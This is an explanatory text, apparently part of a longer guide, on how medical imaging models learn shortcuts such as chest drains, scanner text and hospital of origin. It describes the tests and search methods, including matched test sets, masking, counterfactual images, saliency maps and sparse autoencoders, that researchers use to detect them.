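A list of differences does not show which ones will persist at a new hospital. For that, it helps to draw how each one arises. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, use a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that changing A, with everything else fixed, would affect B. They add a special symbol for the setting, with an arrow to everything that differs directly between settings. A simplified version for the pneumonia films could look like this, with the setting in capitals:

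```
pneumonia → white patch in the lung
pneumonia → too ill to leave the bed → portable scanner → text on the film
pneumonia → radiologist's report → label
HOSPITAL  → too ill to leave the bed
HOSPITAL  → text on the film
HOSPITAL  → label
```

A causal diagram starts with the disease, its visible signs and the label. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) recommends keeping the disease and the label separate, because nobody observes the disease directly. The next items to add are the steps in the patient's path through the hospital, and then the setting. Leaving out an arrow between two items is also an assumption, that one has no direct effect on the other.

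The next step is to look for routes between each visible feature and the label. The white patch connects to the label through pneumonia, as intended. The text also connects to the label through pneumonia, but via the portable scanner, so it is a possible shortcut. The setting affects two steps on this route, so the link may change in another setting. The text also connects to the label through the hospital whenever the training data combine hospitals with different lettering and different disease rates.

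Some links between a feature and a disease arise only from how patients were selected for the data. Suppose a clinic X-rays people only if they have a fever or a pacemaker. Every patient in its data who has no pacemaker then has a fever, so pneumonia will be more common in these patients than in those with pacemakers. A model could learn that a missing pacemaker points to pneumonia, although pacemakers do not prevent pneumonia. The link would disappear at a clinic that X-rays everyone.

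For each route, Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether it would remain in an unbiased setting. Age would still predict Alzheimer's disease, so a brain-scan model should use it. But if some racial groups have less access to skin clinics, the resulting difference in disease rates may not hold elsewhere. Because the same data can fit two different diagrams, someone who knows how the hospital works has to choose between them.

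The remedy for a failure depends on its cause. In an invented example from Butler and colleagues, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital because the monitoring equipment there makes patients' data look different. The hospital needs to calibrate the measurements. Giving more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones does not help.

### Filling in the table

Developers can use the diagram to fill in the rows of a table, then check each row against the new site. The table below is for the network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH films and intended for Indiana. The numbers come from Zech and colleagues. The entries on projection (the direction in which the X-rays pass through the body) and treatment are inferences, as are all the predicted errors.

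| Feature | Link with the label in training | Expected link in Indiana | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai films, 1.2% of NIH films | None within a single network of outpatients | Lower AUROC than in internal tests |
| Ward | 41.1% in inpatient wards, 32.8% in the emergency department | None, as all are outpatients | Scores too high or low, depending on which ward the films resemble |
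| Scanner and text marks | Differ between departments and hospitals | New machines and lettering | Scores shift, so the threshold may not fit |
| Projection | Bedside films, usually taken from the front, come from sicker patients | Most patients can stand for a film taken from behind | Missed cases |
| Treatment | Tubes and lines more common in sicker patients | Few tubes or lines | Missed cases among untreated patients |
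| Age | Mean 63 at Mount Sinai, 47 at the NIH | Mean 50, link probably weaker | False alarms in older patients, missed cases in younger ones |
| Sex | 45% and 44% women, so little link through the hospital | 57% women | Little |
| Fluid around the lungs | On 46.1% of Mount Sinai films, 11.9% of NIH films | On 3.7% of films | Missed pneumonia without fluid |
| Label | Mount Sinai counts possible pneumonia | Stricter rule | Flags on doubtful films count as false alarms |

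The fall in AUROC from 0.931 to 0.815 fits the first row, but the table was filled in after the result was known, so it did not predict the fall. The table is useful for choosing which features to test. Hospital of origin comes first because its link is strong and will certainly change, while sex can be tested later.

A link that stays the same also needs an entry if doctors learn nothing new from it, as with the chest drain. Portable scanners may be another example, because doctors already know which patients are too ill to leave their beds.

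Before settling on the rows, developers can check them against the five kinds of difference named in *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019). These are differences in the population, how common the disease is, how it appears, how machines acquire the images, and how people annotate them.

### What a list misses

Nobody can list every feature that could mislead a model. In a 2024 study, Brandon Hill and two colleagues trained networks on knee X-rays from a US arthritis study to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Knee X-rays don't show either habit, but the networks predicted avoidance of refried beans with what *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* calls "moderate accuracy". According to NHPR's *Dartmouth study shows AI could be ‘double-edged sword’ in medical research* (2024), the networks relied on race, sex, the city where the patient had the X-ray and the scanner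 model.

In an earlier paper from the same group, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a network to identify which clinical centre had produced an X-ray, and it was right more than 95% of the time. Patients and their outcomes differed considerably between centres, so recognising the centre could help a model predict almost anything that varied by region, including diet.

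The team tried to remove such cues, with little success. When they prevented a network from learning one cue, it learned another that it had previously ignored, as Hill explains in Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. A network could even learn the year an X-ray was taken, which few people would think to list. Because a model may start using a feature it had ignored once another is blocked, developers need to retest the whole list after each such change.

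## Testing whether a model uses a suspected feature

Once developers have a list of suspected features, they can test whether the model uses each one. Researchers have used seven main tests, which differ in how much they prove and how much access they need. Five need only the model's scores, so a hospital can run them without seeing the product's code. Probes also need the model's embeddings, and shortcut testing requires retraining the model.

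### Probes

Probes give the weakest evidence because they cannot show that a model uses a feature. They also succeed very often. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used a network pretrained on everyday images to turn hip X-rays into embeddings. Simple classifiers given these embeddings predicted each of 20 properties better than chance. The AUROC was 1.00 for the scanner model and 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, compared with 0.78 for the fracture itself.

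Software that runs many detectors on the same embeddings has a similar limit. When Cajas and colleagues tried such detectors on artificial data with no shortcut, three raised a false alarm every time. Requiring at least seven of twelve detectors to agree removed the false alarms, but wide agreement still mainly shows that a feature is encoded. The next step is therefore to look at the scores.

### Splitting the test set by the feature

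The simplest test of whether a model uses a feature compares its accuracy on cases with and without that feature. This requires test cases labeled for the feature, but no access to the model's internals. If the model relies on the feature, it should miss the disease more often in patients without the feature and raise more false alarms in patients with it. The timing test on Epic's sepsis model similarly separated scores by whether a doctor had acted.

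*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) made the chest drain the standard example. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a research model, a copy of CheXNet, and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set, where 80% of collapsed lungs had one. The AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Positive predictive value was 90% with a drain and 60% without.

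The model thus did worst on untreated patients, whose films radiologists should read first, according to guidance from the American College of Radiology (ACR).

A gap between groups can also have causes other than a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also split the test set of a hip fracture detector, which found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Subtle fractures are harder to see, which can explain this gap without a shortcut. Poor labels can also produce a gap. A model trained to spot abnormal bone and joint X-rays had an AUROC of 0.98 for films showing metal hardware and 0.76 for films showing degenerative joint disease, but only 60% of the degenerative cases in the dataset were labeled abnormal.

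One remedy is to compare cases of similar difficulty. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* grouped collapsed lungs by size before testing CheXNet. The model did poorly on cases without drains in every size group, and it improved notably as the share of cases with drains rose, so the size of the collapse can't explain the whole gap in performance.

Later tests of commercial detectors found that they relied on drains less, or in a different way. In 2022, researchers tested Annalise-AI's detector, which the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared, on 985 films from four US hospitals.

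| | Films with a drain | Films without a drain |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| Specificity | 46.8% | 96.2% |

This detector could find untreated collapsed lungs, which the research model often could not. But it wrongly flagged 25 of the 47 films that showed a drain and no collapsed lung. According to Radiology Business' *AI triages pneumothorax patients with differentiated diagnoses*, the researchers likened it to a human reader who uses accompanying findings such as drains to gain sensitivity but loses specificity. The vendor was involved in the study.

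The most recent result comes from Fujifilm's CXR-AID, which the University of Tokyo Hospital has used since April 2023. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (Nakamura, Wada and colleagues, 2026) checked the software's output against CT scans. It detected 34 of 50 collapsed lungs with a drain (68%) and 42 of 64 without one (66%), so there was no sign that it relied on the drain.

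The Tokyo comparison was small and did not adjust for the size of the collapse, which strongly affected sensitivity. After adjustment for repeated scans of the same patients, sensitivity was 97% for large air pockets and 45% for small ones. Drains remove air, so drained lungs may have smaller pockets. A model that used drains to compensate could therefore show equal sensitivity with and without them. The comparison also included only collapsed lungs, so it could not reveal false alarms like those of the Annalise-AI detector.

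### Matched test sets

Splitting works poorly when several features occur together. A patient who has fallen may also be older, have an urgent order and go to the emergency department's scanner. Matching accounts for all of them at once. For each patient with the disease, the tester picks a patient without it who is similar on every recorded feature. The recorded features then no longer predict the disease within the test set, and a model that relies on them alone should do no better than guessing.

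Badgeley and colleagues applied this to a research model for hip fractures. They had 23,602 X-rays from 9,024 patients, and 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. They built four test sets, each with the same 207 fracture X-rays and about as many without fractures, and matched the two groups more strictly each time.

| Features matched between patients with and without a fracture | AUROC |
|---|---|
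| None (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent fall | 0.67 |
| The same, plus hospital-process variables such as scanner, department and order priority | 0.52 |

With everything matched, the 95% confidence interval for the model's AUROC ran from 0.46 to 0.58, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Hospital-process variables alone predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89, and adding the image did not measurably improve the prediction, so a doctor who already knew those variables would have learned little from the model.

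The researchers then repeated the test on an Australian hip fracture model, the one that did worse on subtle fractures. Its AUROC was 0.99 on both the random and the fully matched set, so matching does not ruin every model's performance. The Australian data had fewer variables to match on, though, so the model could still have relied on something nobody had recorded.

A drop in AUROC after matching shows that the matched variables mattered as a group, but not which one the model used. Some of them, such as age and a recent fall, are real risk factors, so part of the lost accuracy was legitimate. Matched patients without a fracture may also have other injuries that make their X-rays harder to classify.

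### Paired images

A tester can compare two images of the same patient, one with the feature and one without. This avoids the differences between patients that complicate the split and matched tests. The tester needs only the model's scores, but has to be able to add or remove the feature. The model counts as relying on the feature if its score changes clearly more than it does between two ordinary images of the same patient.

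The skin-marking result for a melanoma detector, mentioned earlier, comes from a test of this kind. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler, Fink and colleagues tested a market-approved classifier on the same moles with and without surgical ink. Of 107 benign moles, it correctly classified 90 as benign without ink (84.1% specificity), but only 49 with ink (45.8%). Cropping the marked images to little more than the mole raised specificity to 97.2%. Cropping is a useful check because it removed the ink without requiring a new photograph.

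The harm from a model's reliance on surgical markings depends on which lesions people mark. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* kept images with these markings in its data, on the grounds that ink was less of a problem when every lesion was a melanoma that needed removal. It noted a theoretical risk that doctors might outline the more suspicious-looking lesions. If they did, a model could use ink as a proxy for thickness rather than for malignancy.

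Paired images can mislead if something else changes between the two shots, such as the lighting or the distance from the skin. Many features also cannot be tested this way. Researchers cannot change a patient's age between shots, and inserting a drain just for a test would be unethical.

### Masking

Masking blacks out part of an image. If a model can still detect a lung disease when the lungs are masked, it must be using something else. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) applied this test to 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a public Spanish dataset. They trained one set of models on full images, two on images without the lungs and two on images of the lungs alone. For each kind of masking, one set had masks that followed the outline of the lungs and the other had rectangular masks, because an exact outline leaves the shape of the lungs visible.

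Age or sex alone may predict disease to some extent, so performance without the lungs should be compared with more than the AUROC of 0.5 expected by chance. For this comparison, the researchers predicted each disease from birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray, which gave an AUROC of 0.60 for pneumonia. Models trained and tested on X-rays with a black rectangle over the lungs reached at least 0.74.

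Some signs of disease lie outside the lungs. The heart remains partly visible, and fluid can collect in the space around the lungs. To test whether these signs could explain the result, the researchers gave masked films to a radiology resident. The resident identified two of the 35 cases of disease on films without lungs, one of them an enlarged heart. This supports the view that the models used features doctors do not, but the evidence comes from a single reader, who also found some full films hard to judge without more information.

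Training a new model on images with the lungs masked shows what information remains outside the lungs, much as a probe does, but not whether the original model uses it. Running the original model on masked images tests use more directly, but the black areas are unlike anything in its training data, so it may make errors even if it doesn't use the masked region. Sourget and colleagues ran both tests. Their models trained on full images did better on images without lungs than on images showing only the lungs, cut to their exact outline. On the latter, they performed near or below chance for three of the five conditions. They did much better when the lungs were cut out as a rectangle that included some of the surrounding area, which suggests that they used structures near the lungs.

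The same study shows how masking can miss a shortcut. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and doctors look for it in photographs of the eye by examining the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Models trained and tested on the same kind of image gave these results on 1,345 photographs taken with three cameras:

| Visible part of the photograph | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.68 |
| Disc only, exact outline | 0.78 |
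| Disc only, in a rectangle | 0.64 |
| Disc removed, exact outline | 0.58 |
| Disc removed, in a rectangle | 0.44 |

The models did well with the disc and were close to guessing without it, which suggests that they used the disc but does not show whether they used the right property of it. Doctors compare the disc with the cup, a hollow at its centre, because the size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma. The researchers enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma photographs and left the healthy ones unchanged. For the model trained on discs alone, the AUROC rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement and stayed there, which means that the model ranked every photograph with a larger visible area as more likely to show glaucoma than any unchanged one.

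The enlargement also exposed a rim of surrounding tissue, and the models in this test were trained on masked photographs, so the result is weaker evidence about the model trained on whole photographs. It does show that accuracy under masking can reveal which part of a photograph a model gets information from, but not which property of that part it uses. Disc size varies between populations, so a model that relied on it could do worse in a population that was rare in its training data.

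### Edited images and the control edit

Image generators can now create pairs of images that nobody could photograph, by adding a feature to a real image. The altered copy, called a counterfactual image, differs from the original in one property. Simple edits also work, such as erasing a drain or, as in one study of COVID-19 models, swapping the text markers between films.

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents a free tool that adds a chosen finding to a chest X-ray from a short text request. Two radiology readers judged about 93% of 800 edited X-rays realistic. For the six findings that the researchers kept, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of the edited X-rays. The researchers then took real X-rays with no reported findings, added one finding at a time, and ran the originals and the edited copies through four published models that score many diseases at once.

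Adding one finding changed the scores for the others in all four models. In a foundation model called ELIXR-B, scores for pneumonia and fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. Another foundation model, Ark+, showed the least reliance overall, but adding a lung mass raised its scores for every other finding by 20 to 58 points. The models seem to use signs of one illness as evidence for others, perhaps because sicker patients in the training data tended to have several illnesses.

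Some of these increases may have been correct, because the tool also added findings the researchers had not requested. When they asked for another finding, an enlarged heart also appeared in 35% to 50% of films, and in 92% when they asked for fluid in the lungs, which heart failure often causes. A model should raise its score for an enlarged heart on those films. Cooke and colleagues also warn that the tool may leave subtle changes that a model can detect but people cannot see.

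A control edit helps separate the effect of the feature from the effect of editing. It runs the same film through the same editing tool without adding or removing the feature. Suppose that adding a lung mass raises a model's pneumonia score by 30 points, and a control edit that adds nothing raises it by 12. Then only about 18 points can be due to the mass and whatever appeared with it. If the test erases a drain, a suitable control would be to erase an equally large strip elsewhere on the film.

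A control edit that adds nothing will not correct for an unwanted enlarged heart, since the tool may enlarge the heart only when it adds a finding. Radiologists need to inspect the edited films and discard any with unrequested changes, or testers can add an enlarged heart by itself and measure its effect.

The researchers also trained a new model on both real and edited films. It depended much less on unrelated findings, and its AUROC on real films from outside sources improved for five of the six findings, by 1% to 11%. Improvement on real films suggests that at least part of the original model's reliance on them was real and not an effect of the editing tool. However, the new model tended to underestimate a second finding when one was already present, because each edited film had only one added finding.

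### Shortcut testing and features such as age

All the tests so far check whether a feature affects the score. That is often the wrong thing to check for a real risk factor such as age, because a sound model may need to use it.

Using age becomes a problem when its link to the disease is stronger in the training data than in the patients the model will be used on. Suppose heart failure affects 10% of younger patients both in the training data and at a new hospital, but 50% of older patients in the training data and 20% at the hospital. If a film shows no sign either way, a model that has learned the training rates will put an older patient's risk at 50% instead of 20%. A model that ignored age would also be wrong, because it would give both groups the same risk, so only the exaggerated part of age's effect is a shortcut.

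Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, tested how well a model performs when its training data exaggerate the link between age and heart failure. They trained a model to detect heart failure on X-rays selected so that patients with the condition were mostly aged 63 or over, then tested it on patients among whom age and heart failure were not linked. Its AUROC was 0.66 (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.77). They trained a second model to detect pneumonia from data without the age skew, then retrained only its last layer on the skewed heart failure data. Its AUROC was 0.84 (0.73 to 0.92). The confidence intervals were wide, but the gap suggests that the first model had relied on age at the expense of signs of disease.

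Brown and colleagues designed shortcut testing for attributes of this kind. Because models that encode age equally well can differ greatly in fairness, as their earlier comparison showed, the test varies the encoding and tracks what happens to fairness:

1. Developers give the model a second output that predicts age from the same embedding as the diagnosis.
2. They train many copies. In some, training rewards the embedding for containing information about age, and in others it penalises this, to different degrees.
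3. For each copy, they measure how accurately a probe can read age and how much the model's performance differs between age groups.
4. They check whether the two measurements rise and fall together across the copies.

If the performance gap grows as the model encodes age more strongly, the model is probably using age in a way that causes the gap. If the gap stays the same, it more likely has another cause, such as poorer images or labels for one age group. Brown and colleagues also found cases like this, where removing information about age would not have fixed the unfairness.

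Shortcut testing is the most useful test for an attribute that is both a shortcut and a risk factor, because it does not assume that the attribute should have no effect. But it requires the training data and retraining the model many times, so it is a test for developers rather than hospitals. Changing how strongly the model encodes the attribute can also make it worse at learning signs of disease, so developers should check that overall accuracy stays acceptable. Strictly, the result applies to the training method and data, and a finished product may behave differently from the retrained copies.

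### Choosing a test

The choice depends mostly on what the tester can change and whether the feature has a legitimate use.

| Situation | Test | Result that suggests reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings are available and the aim is to rule features out | Probe | None, but a failed probe is evidence against reliance |
| Test cases carry a label for the feature | Split test set | More misses without the feature, or more false alarms with it |
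| Several recorded features occur together | Matched test set | AUROC falls towards 0.5 |
| The tester can add or remove the feature on the same patient | Paired images | Score changes more than between two ordinary images |
| Signs of the disease lie in a known part of the image | Masking | Accuracy without that part exceeds what patient data alone would give |
| Only software can add or remove the feature | Edited images with a control edit | Score changes more than after the control edit |
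| The feature may be a real risk factor and developers can retrain | Shortcut testing | Performance gap grows with the encoding of the feature |

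## Searching for features nobody suspected

All the tests above start from a suspected feature, but no list of suspected features is complete. Search methods start from the model or its errors instead. Developers mainly use saliency maps, generated counterfactual images, grouping of errors and sparse autoencoders. These methods only suggest features, which developers then have to test in the same way as any other suspected feature.

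### The COVID-19 X-ray study

In 2020, many research groups published models that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays almost perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington examined what such models had learned. They first had to rebuild the models because other groups had released instructions but not the trained models, DeGrave explains in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

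They built two datasets. Dataset I was assembled in the usual way. All its COVID-19 films came from a public collection of 408 X-rays, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, and nearly all its other films came from the NIH set of 112,120, so almost any difference between the two sources predicted the label. To make Dataset II fairer, they took both kinds of film from the same region of Spain, combining 96,270 films without COVID-19 from one hospital in Valencia with 1,596 COVID-19 films from several hospitals nearby.

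| Training data | AUROC on new films from the same dataset | AUROC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The first model's advantage over guessing fell by about half, from 0.49 to 0.26. The second model lost even more, although its films came from a single region. Simpler networks did no better on outside data. The gap also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it, so a difference in labelling could not explain it.

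To find out what the models used, the researchers made saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the output. Their method, Expected Gradients, has four steps:

1. Take the film to be explained and a comparison film, here one without COVID-19 from the training data.
2. Blend the comparison film gradually into the other, and at points along the way measure how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter.
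3. Multiply each pixel's average sensitivity by the difference in its brightness between the two films.
4. Repeat with many comparison films and average the results.

If a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 in the film and 0.2 in the comparison, and the average sensitivity is 3, its importance is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on the film, or the edges of the image. The map for one COVID-19 film was brightest at the bottom corners, and the map for another highlighted only the diaphragm.

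Earlier work had found that saliency maps of medical models often miss the diseased area. The maps could be wrong, or they could be right and the models might not rely on that area. The researchers therefore checked their maps on 100 films that the model had classified as negative. They replaced the 10% of pixels that the map ranked highest with pixels from an average COVID-19 film, and this changed the model's score more than replacing the same number of random pixels.

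A saliency map explains only one film at a time, so the researchers trained a pair of image generators, using a method called CycleGAN, to see what distinguished positive films from negative ones overall. One generator redraws negative films until a separate network cannot distinguish them from positive ones, and the second generator does the reverse. To limit how much the generators change, a film that is redrawn and then converted back must roughly match the original. The generators made the lungs whiter or darker, as real disease would, but they also added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the borders.

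These generators learn how two sets of films differ, whether or not the classifier uses the difference. When the researchers ran the redrawn films through their classifiers, the AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.14 for Dataset I and 0.11 for Dataset II. The classifiers usually assigned a redrawn film to its new class, so the generators had altered most of what the classifiers relied on. But this result does not show how much of the drop came from changes to the lungs and how much from changes to the lettering.

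The researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative film. The negative film's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one in two. The positive film's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell from about 22,000:1 to about 80:1. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive film's score as much as the marker swap did, and only four raised the negative film's score more.

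Shoulders tended to sit at the upper border in COVID-19 films and slightly lower in the others. When the researchers copied a COVID-negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the film, the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about 700-fold, and again only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect. These single-film examples show that the model can use a marker or a shoulder, but they don't show how often these features decide the result.

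### Shortcuts that also work at the outside hospital

The models still did better than chance on outside films, but not necessarily because they recognised the disease. Shoulder position differed between COVID-19 and comparison films in the same way in both datasets, so a model that relied on it would keep some of its accuracy. Networks could also identify a patient's sex in films from either dataset. In both datasets, the share of men was 7.7 percentage points higher in the COVID-19 films than in the comparison films. By the formula given earlier for a feature that is either present or absent, sex alone would give an AUROC of about 0.54. That advantage is small, but in external validation it would look like skill at recognising the disease, and several such features could add up.

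Other links with COVID-19 reversed between the two datasets. In Dataset I, films taken from the front made up 26% of the COVID-19 collection and 40% of the NIH set, but in Dataset II they made up 58% of the Spanish COVID-19 films and 5% of the Spanish comparison films. Learning this link from Dataset I would make a model do worse on Dataset II.

The researchers concluded that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their models' performance. This is plausible because half the models' advantage disappeared on outside patients, and shortcuts probably explain part of the rest. The exact share is unknown because an external AUROC combines the effects of real skill, shortcuts that still help and shortcuts that now hurt. Matching the outside patients on sex, position and type of film would give a better estimate. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that each hospital supplying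 training data should contribute films both with and without the disease.

### Right place, wrong property

A saliency map gives each pixel one number. Like masking, it can show that the model used an area, but not whether the area's brightness, texture, size or outline mattered. A map centred on the optic disc would have looked reassuring for the glaucoma model, even though that model relied on the size of the visible area.

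Some features don't occupy a separate area of the image. If one hospital's scanner produces sharper films, a model may recognise the sharpness from the fine detail of the lungs, and the map will highlight the lungs. In skin photographs, a mole's colour, pigment pattern and outline overlap, and the colour balance affects the whole picture. A counterfactual image is more informative in these cases because it shows how the area would have to change to alter the model's output.

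### An audit of five skin cancer classifiers

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) used counterfactual images to look for the features that five skin-lesion classifiers rely on. Two were consumer smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. The others were a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier, an academic model whose later version has European approval, and a model built like the winner of a 2020 competition. Developers of some other prominent models declined to share them.

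The search worked as follows:

1. The researchers trained an image generator together with each classifier. It learned to make realistic copies of a photograph that stayed close to the original but moved the classifier's score up or down.
2. For each photograph, it produced one copy that the classifier called benign and another that it called malignant.
3. The team discarded pairs with visible flaws and pairs that did not fall on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold.
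4. Two dermatologists independently examined the remaining pairs in random order, without knowing which copy was which. They chose the one that looked more like melanoma and listed the differences.
5. The team counted how often each difference appeared and which copy showed more of it.

Comparing two generated copies with each other, rather than one copy with the original, guards against flaws that the generator adds to every image, as a control edit does. The researchers also changed an existing generator so that it would alter only what affected the classifier's score.

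The most common difference across thousands of images was darker pigment in the lesion, which the dermatologists noted in most pairs for every classifier. The classifiers nearly always called the darker copy malignant, which agrees with medical practice. Three classifiers, including both apps, also responded to irregular pigment networks, which dermatologists use too. But the audit found features that nobody had reported before, such as the texture of the skin around the lesion and the colour balance of the photograph. Colour balance is a likely source of failure because it depends on the camera and the lighting.

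The counts do not measure how strongly each feature affects the score. Dermatologists may overlook a faint change that moves the score a lot, and a generator may produce some kinds of change more often than others. All five classifiers did poorly on a set of outside images, but the audit does not show that skin texture or colour balance was the reason. Those images also included a wider range of skin tones and rarer diseases.

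Generators have improved since then. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly tell generated retinal images from real ones. Realistic images are easier for doctors to judge, but the generator may still not vary every feature the model uses.

### Grouping errors

The simplest way to search is to read through a model's mistakes. A radiologist who did this noticed that a research model was missing collapsed lungs without drains. When there are too many mistakes to read one by one, software can group the missed cases and false alarms by how similar their embeddings are. A doctor then looks for a feature that the cases in each group share, and checks whether the model also does worse on other cases with that feature.

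This approach depends on the model making errors. If the shortcut holds throughout the test data, the model makes few mistakes, as the COVID-19 models did on films from their own datasets, and there is little to group. Errors on outside data are more useful. Researchers can also group the saliency maps of all cases, including those the model got right, and look for a recurring pattern. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) credits earlier researchers with finding shortcuts this way without knowing in advance what to look for.

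Searches can also run on text. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) describes a method called BEE, which was used to search a research model that sorted radiology notes by whether they reported a finding. BEE flagged "chest examination" as a phrase the model linked to normal results, probably because normal notes often mention the examination while abnormal ones name the disease. When the researchers added the phrase to every note, the model found 2.2% fewer of the abnormal ones, so it did rely on the phrase, but only slightly.

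### How often searchers find a planted feature

Nobody knows how many shortcuts a real model has, so even when a search finds some, researchers cannot tell how many it missed. They therefore test a search method by planting a shortcut in the training data and checking whether the method finds it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They marked the training images of one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the mark to images it had put in other classes moved more than 85% of them into the marked class, and as sound if it moved less than 10%.

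The researchers scored how closely each saliency map resembled an ideal map that marked only the planted feature. Unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. For hand X-rays with a tag, maps from four methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 on the faulty model, but they also scored 0.46 to 0.61 on a sound model that ignored the tag. So a highlighted tag was not reliable evidence that the model used it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

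The team then asked 200 people to rate a dog classifier from 1 (definitely would not recommend it) to 5 (definitely would). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts and left the others to find any themselves. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, with warning |
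|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw a saliency map rated the faulty model only one point lower than people who saw no explanation, and the typical participant was still undecided about a model that should have been rejected. Only participants who were warned and given the concept test rejected it. That test measures how the output responds to a concept the tester has defined in advance, such as a tag, so it cannot reveal a feature nobody has thought of. The participants were not doctors judging medical images, and doctors might do better or worse.

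In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) got somewhat better results with other methods. They trained models to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting dark edge to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive films. The test films had the same mark in the same proportion, so the AUROC rose as the shortcut became more common, reaching almost 1 at 100%.

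They scored each method by the share of the mark's pixels it ranked among the 10% most important, using only films on which the mark changed the model's answer. They also checked whether the map changed when the mark was removed. The best method for an ordinary network was SHAP, which hides patches of an image in many combinations to estimate how much each contributes to the score. It did very well on the tag but poorly on the vertical lines. Attri-Net, a network designed to produce its own maps, gave the most balanced results and was the only method to show the lines clearly. Guided Backpropagation, a method based on pixel sensitivity, gave similar scores whether or not the model relied on the mark.

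These scores measure whether the maps highlight the right pixels, not whether a person would notice them. The researchers knew where each mark was, and they proposed trials with human searchers as the next step. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) found that explanations often contain a good deal of information about a model's shortcuts, but in forms that people often cannot see. Software that compares many maps might therefore find more than a person looking at them one by one.

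### Comparing maps across models

Achara and colleagues' method, OSCAR, compares maps in this way. It looks for the parts of an image from which a model detects an attribute such as sex, even if no person can see the difference. It needs three models: the one under test, one trained for the same task on data in which sex and disease were not linked, and one that predicts sex.

The software divides every test image into regions. For each model, it ranks the regions by their average importance and takes each region's median rank across all images. It then measures how closely the three models' rankings agree. If, for example, one region of the chest ranks first for the sex model, second for the model under test and ninth for the balanced model, this suggests that the model under test is using information about sex from that region.

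Achara and colleagues tried OSCAR on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans. The agreement with the sex model rose as they strengthened the link between sex and the label in the training data, and it was stable across repeated training runs. Reducing the influence of the suspect regions also narrowed the gap in accuracy between groups. But the evidence is a correlation, since two models may use the same region for different reasons. OSCAR also needs labels for the attribute being tested and two extra models. Because someone must name that attribute in advance, OSCAR can find unexpected image regions linked to it but can't identify attributes nobody suspected.

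### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder searches the model's embeddings instead of the image. The numbers in an embedding are hard to interpret one at a time, because each usually reflects several properties at once. The autoencoder rewrites them as a much longer list of components, of which only a few are active for any image:

1. An encoder turns the embedding, of perhaps 1,500 numbers, into several thousand components.
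2. The network keeps the most active components, often a few dozen, and sets the rest to zero.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original embedding from those few, and training reduces the error.
4. A person or a language model looks at the images that activate a component most strongly and gives it a name, such as "left kidney" or "chest drain".
5. Developers check which named components affect the diagnosis and whether any of them has nothing to do with the disease.

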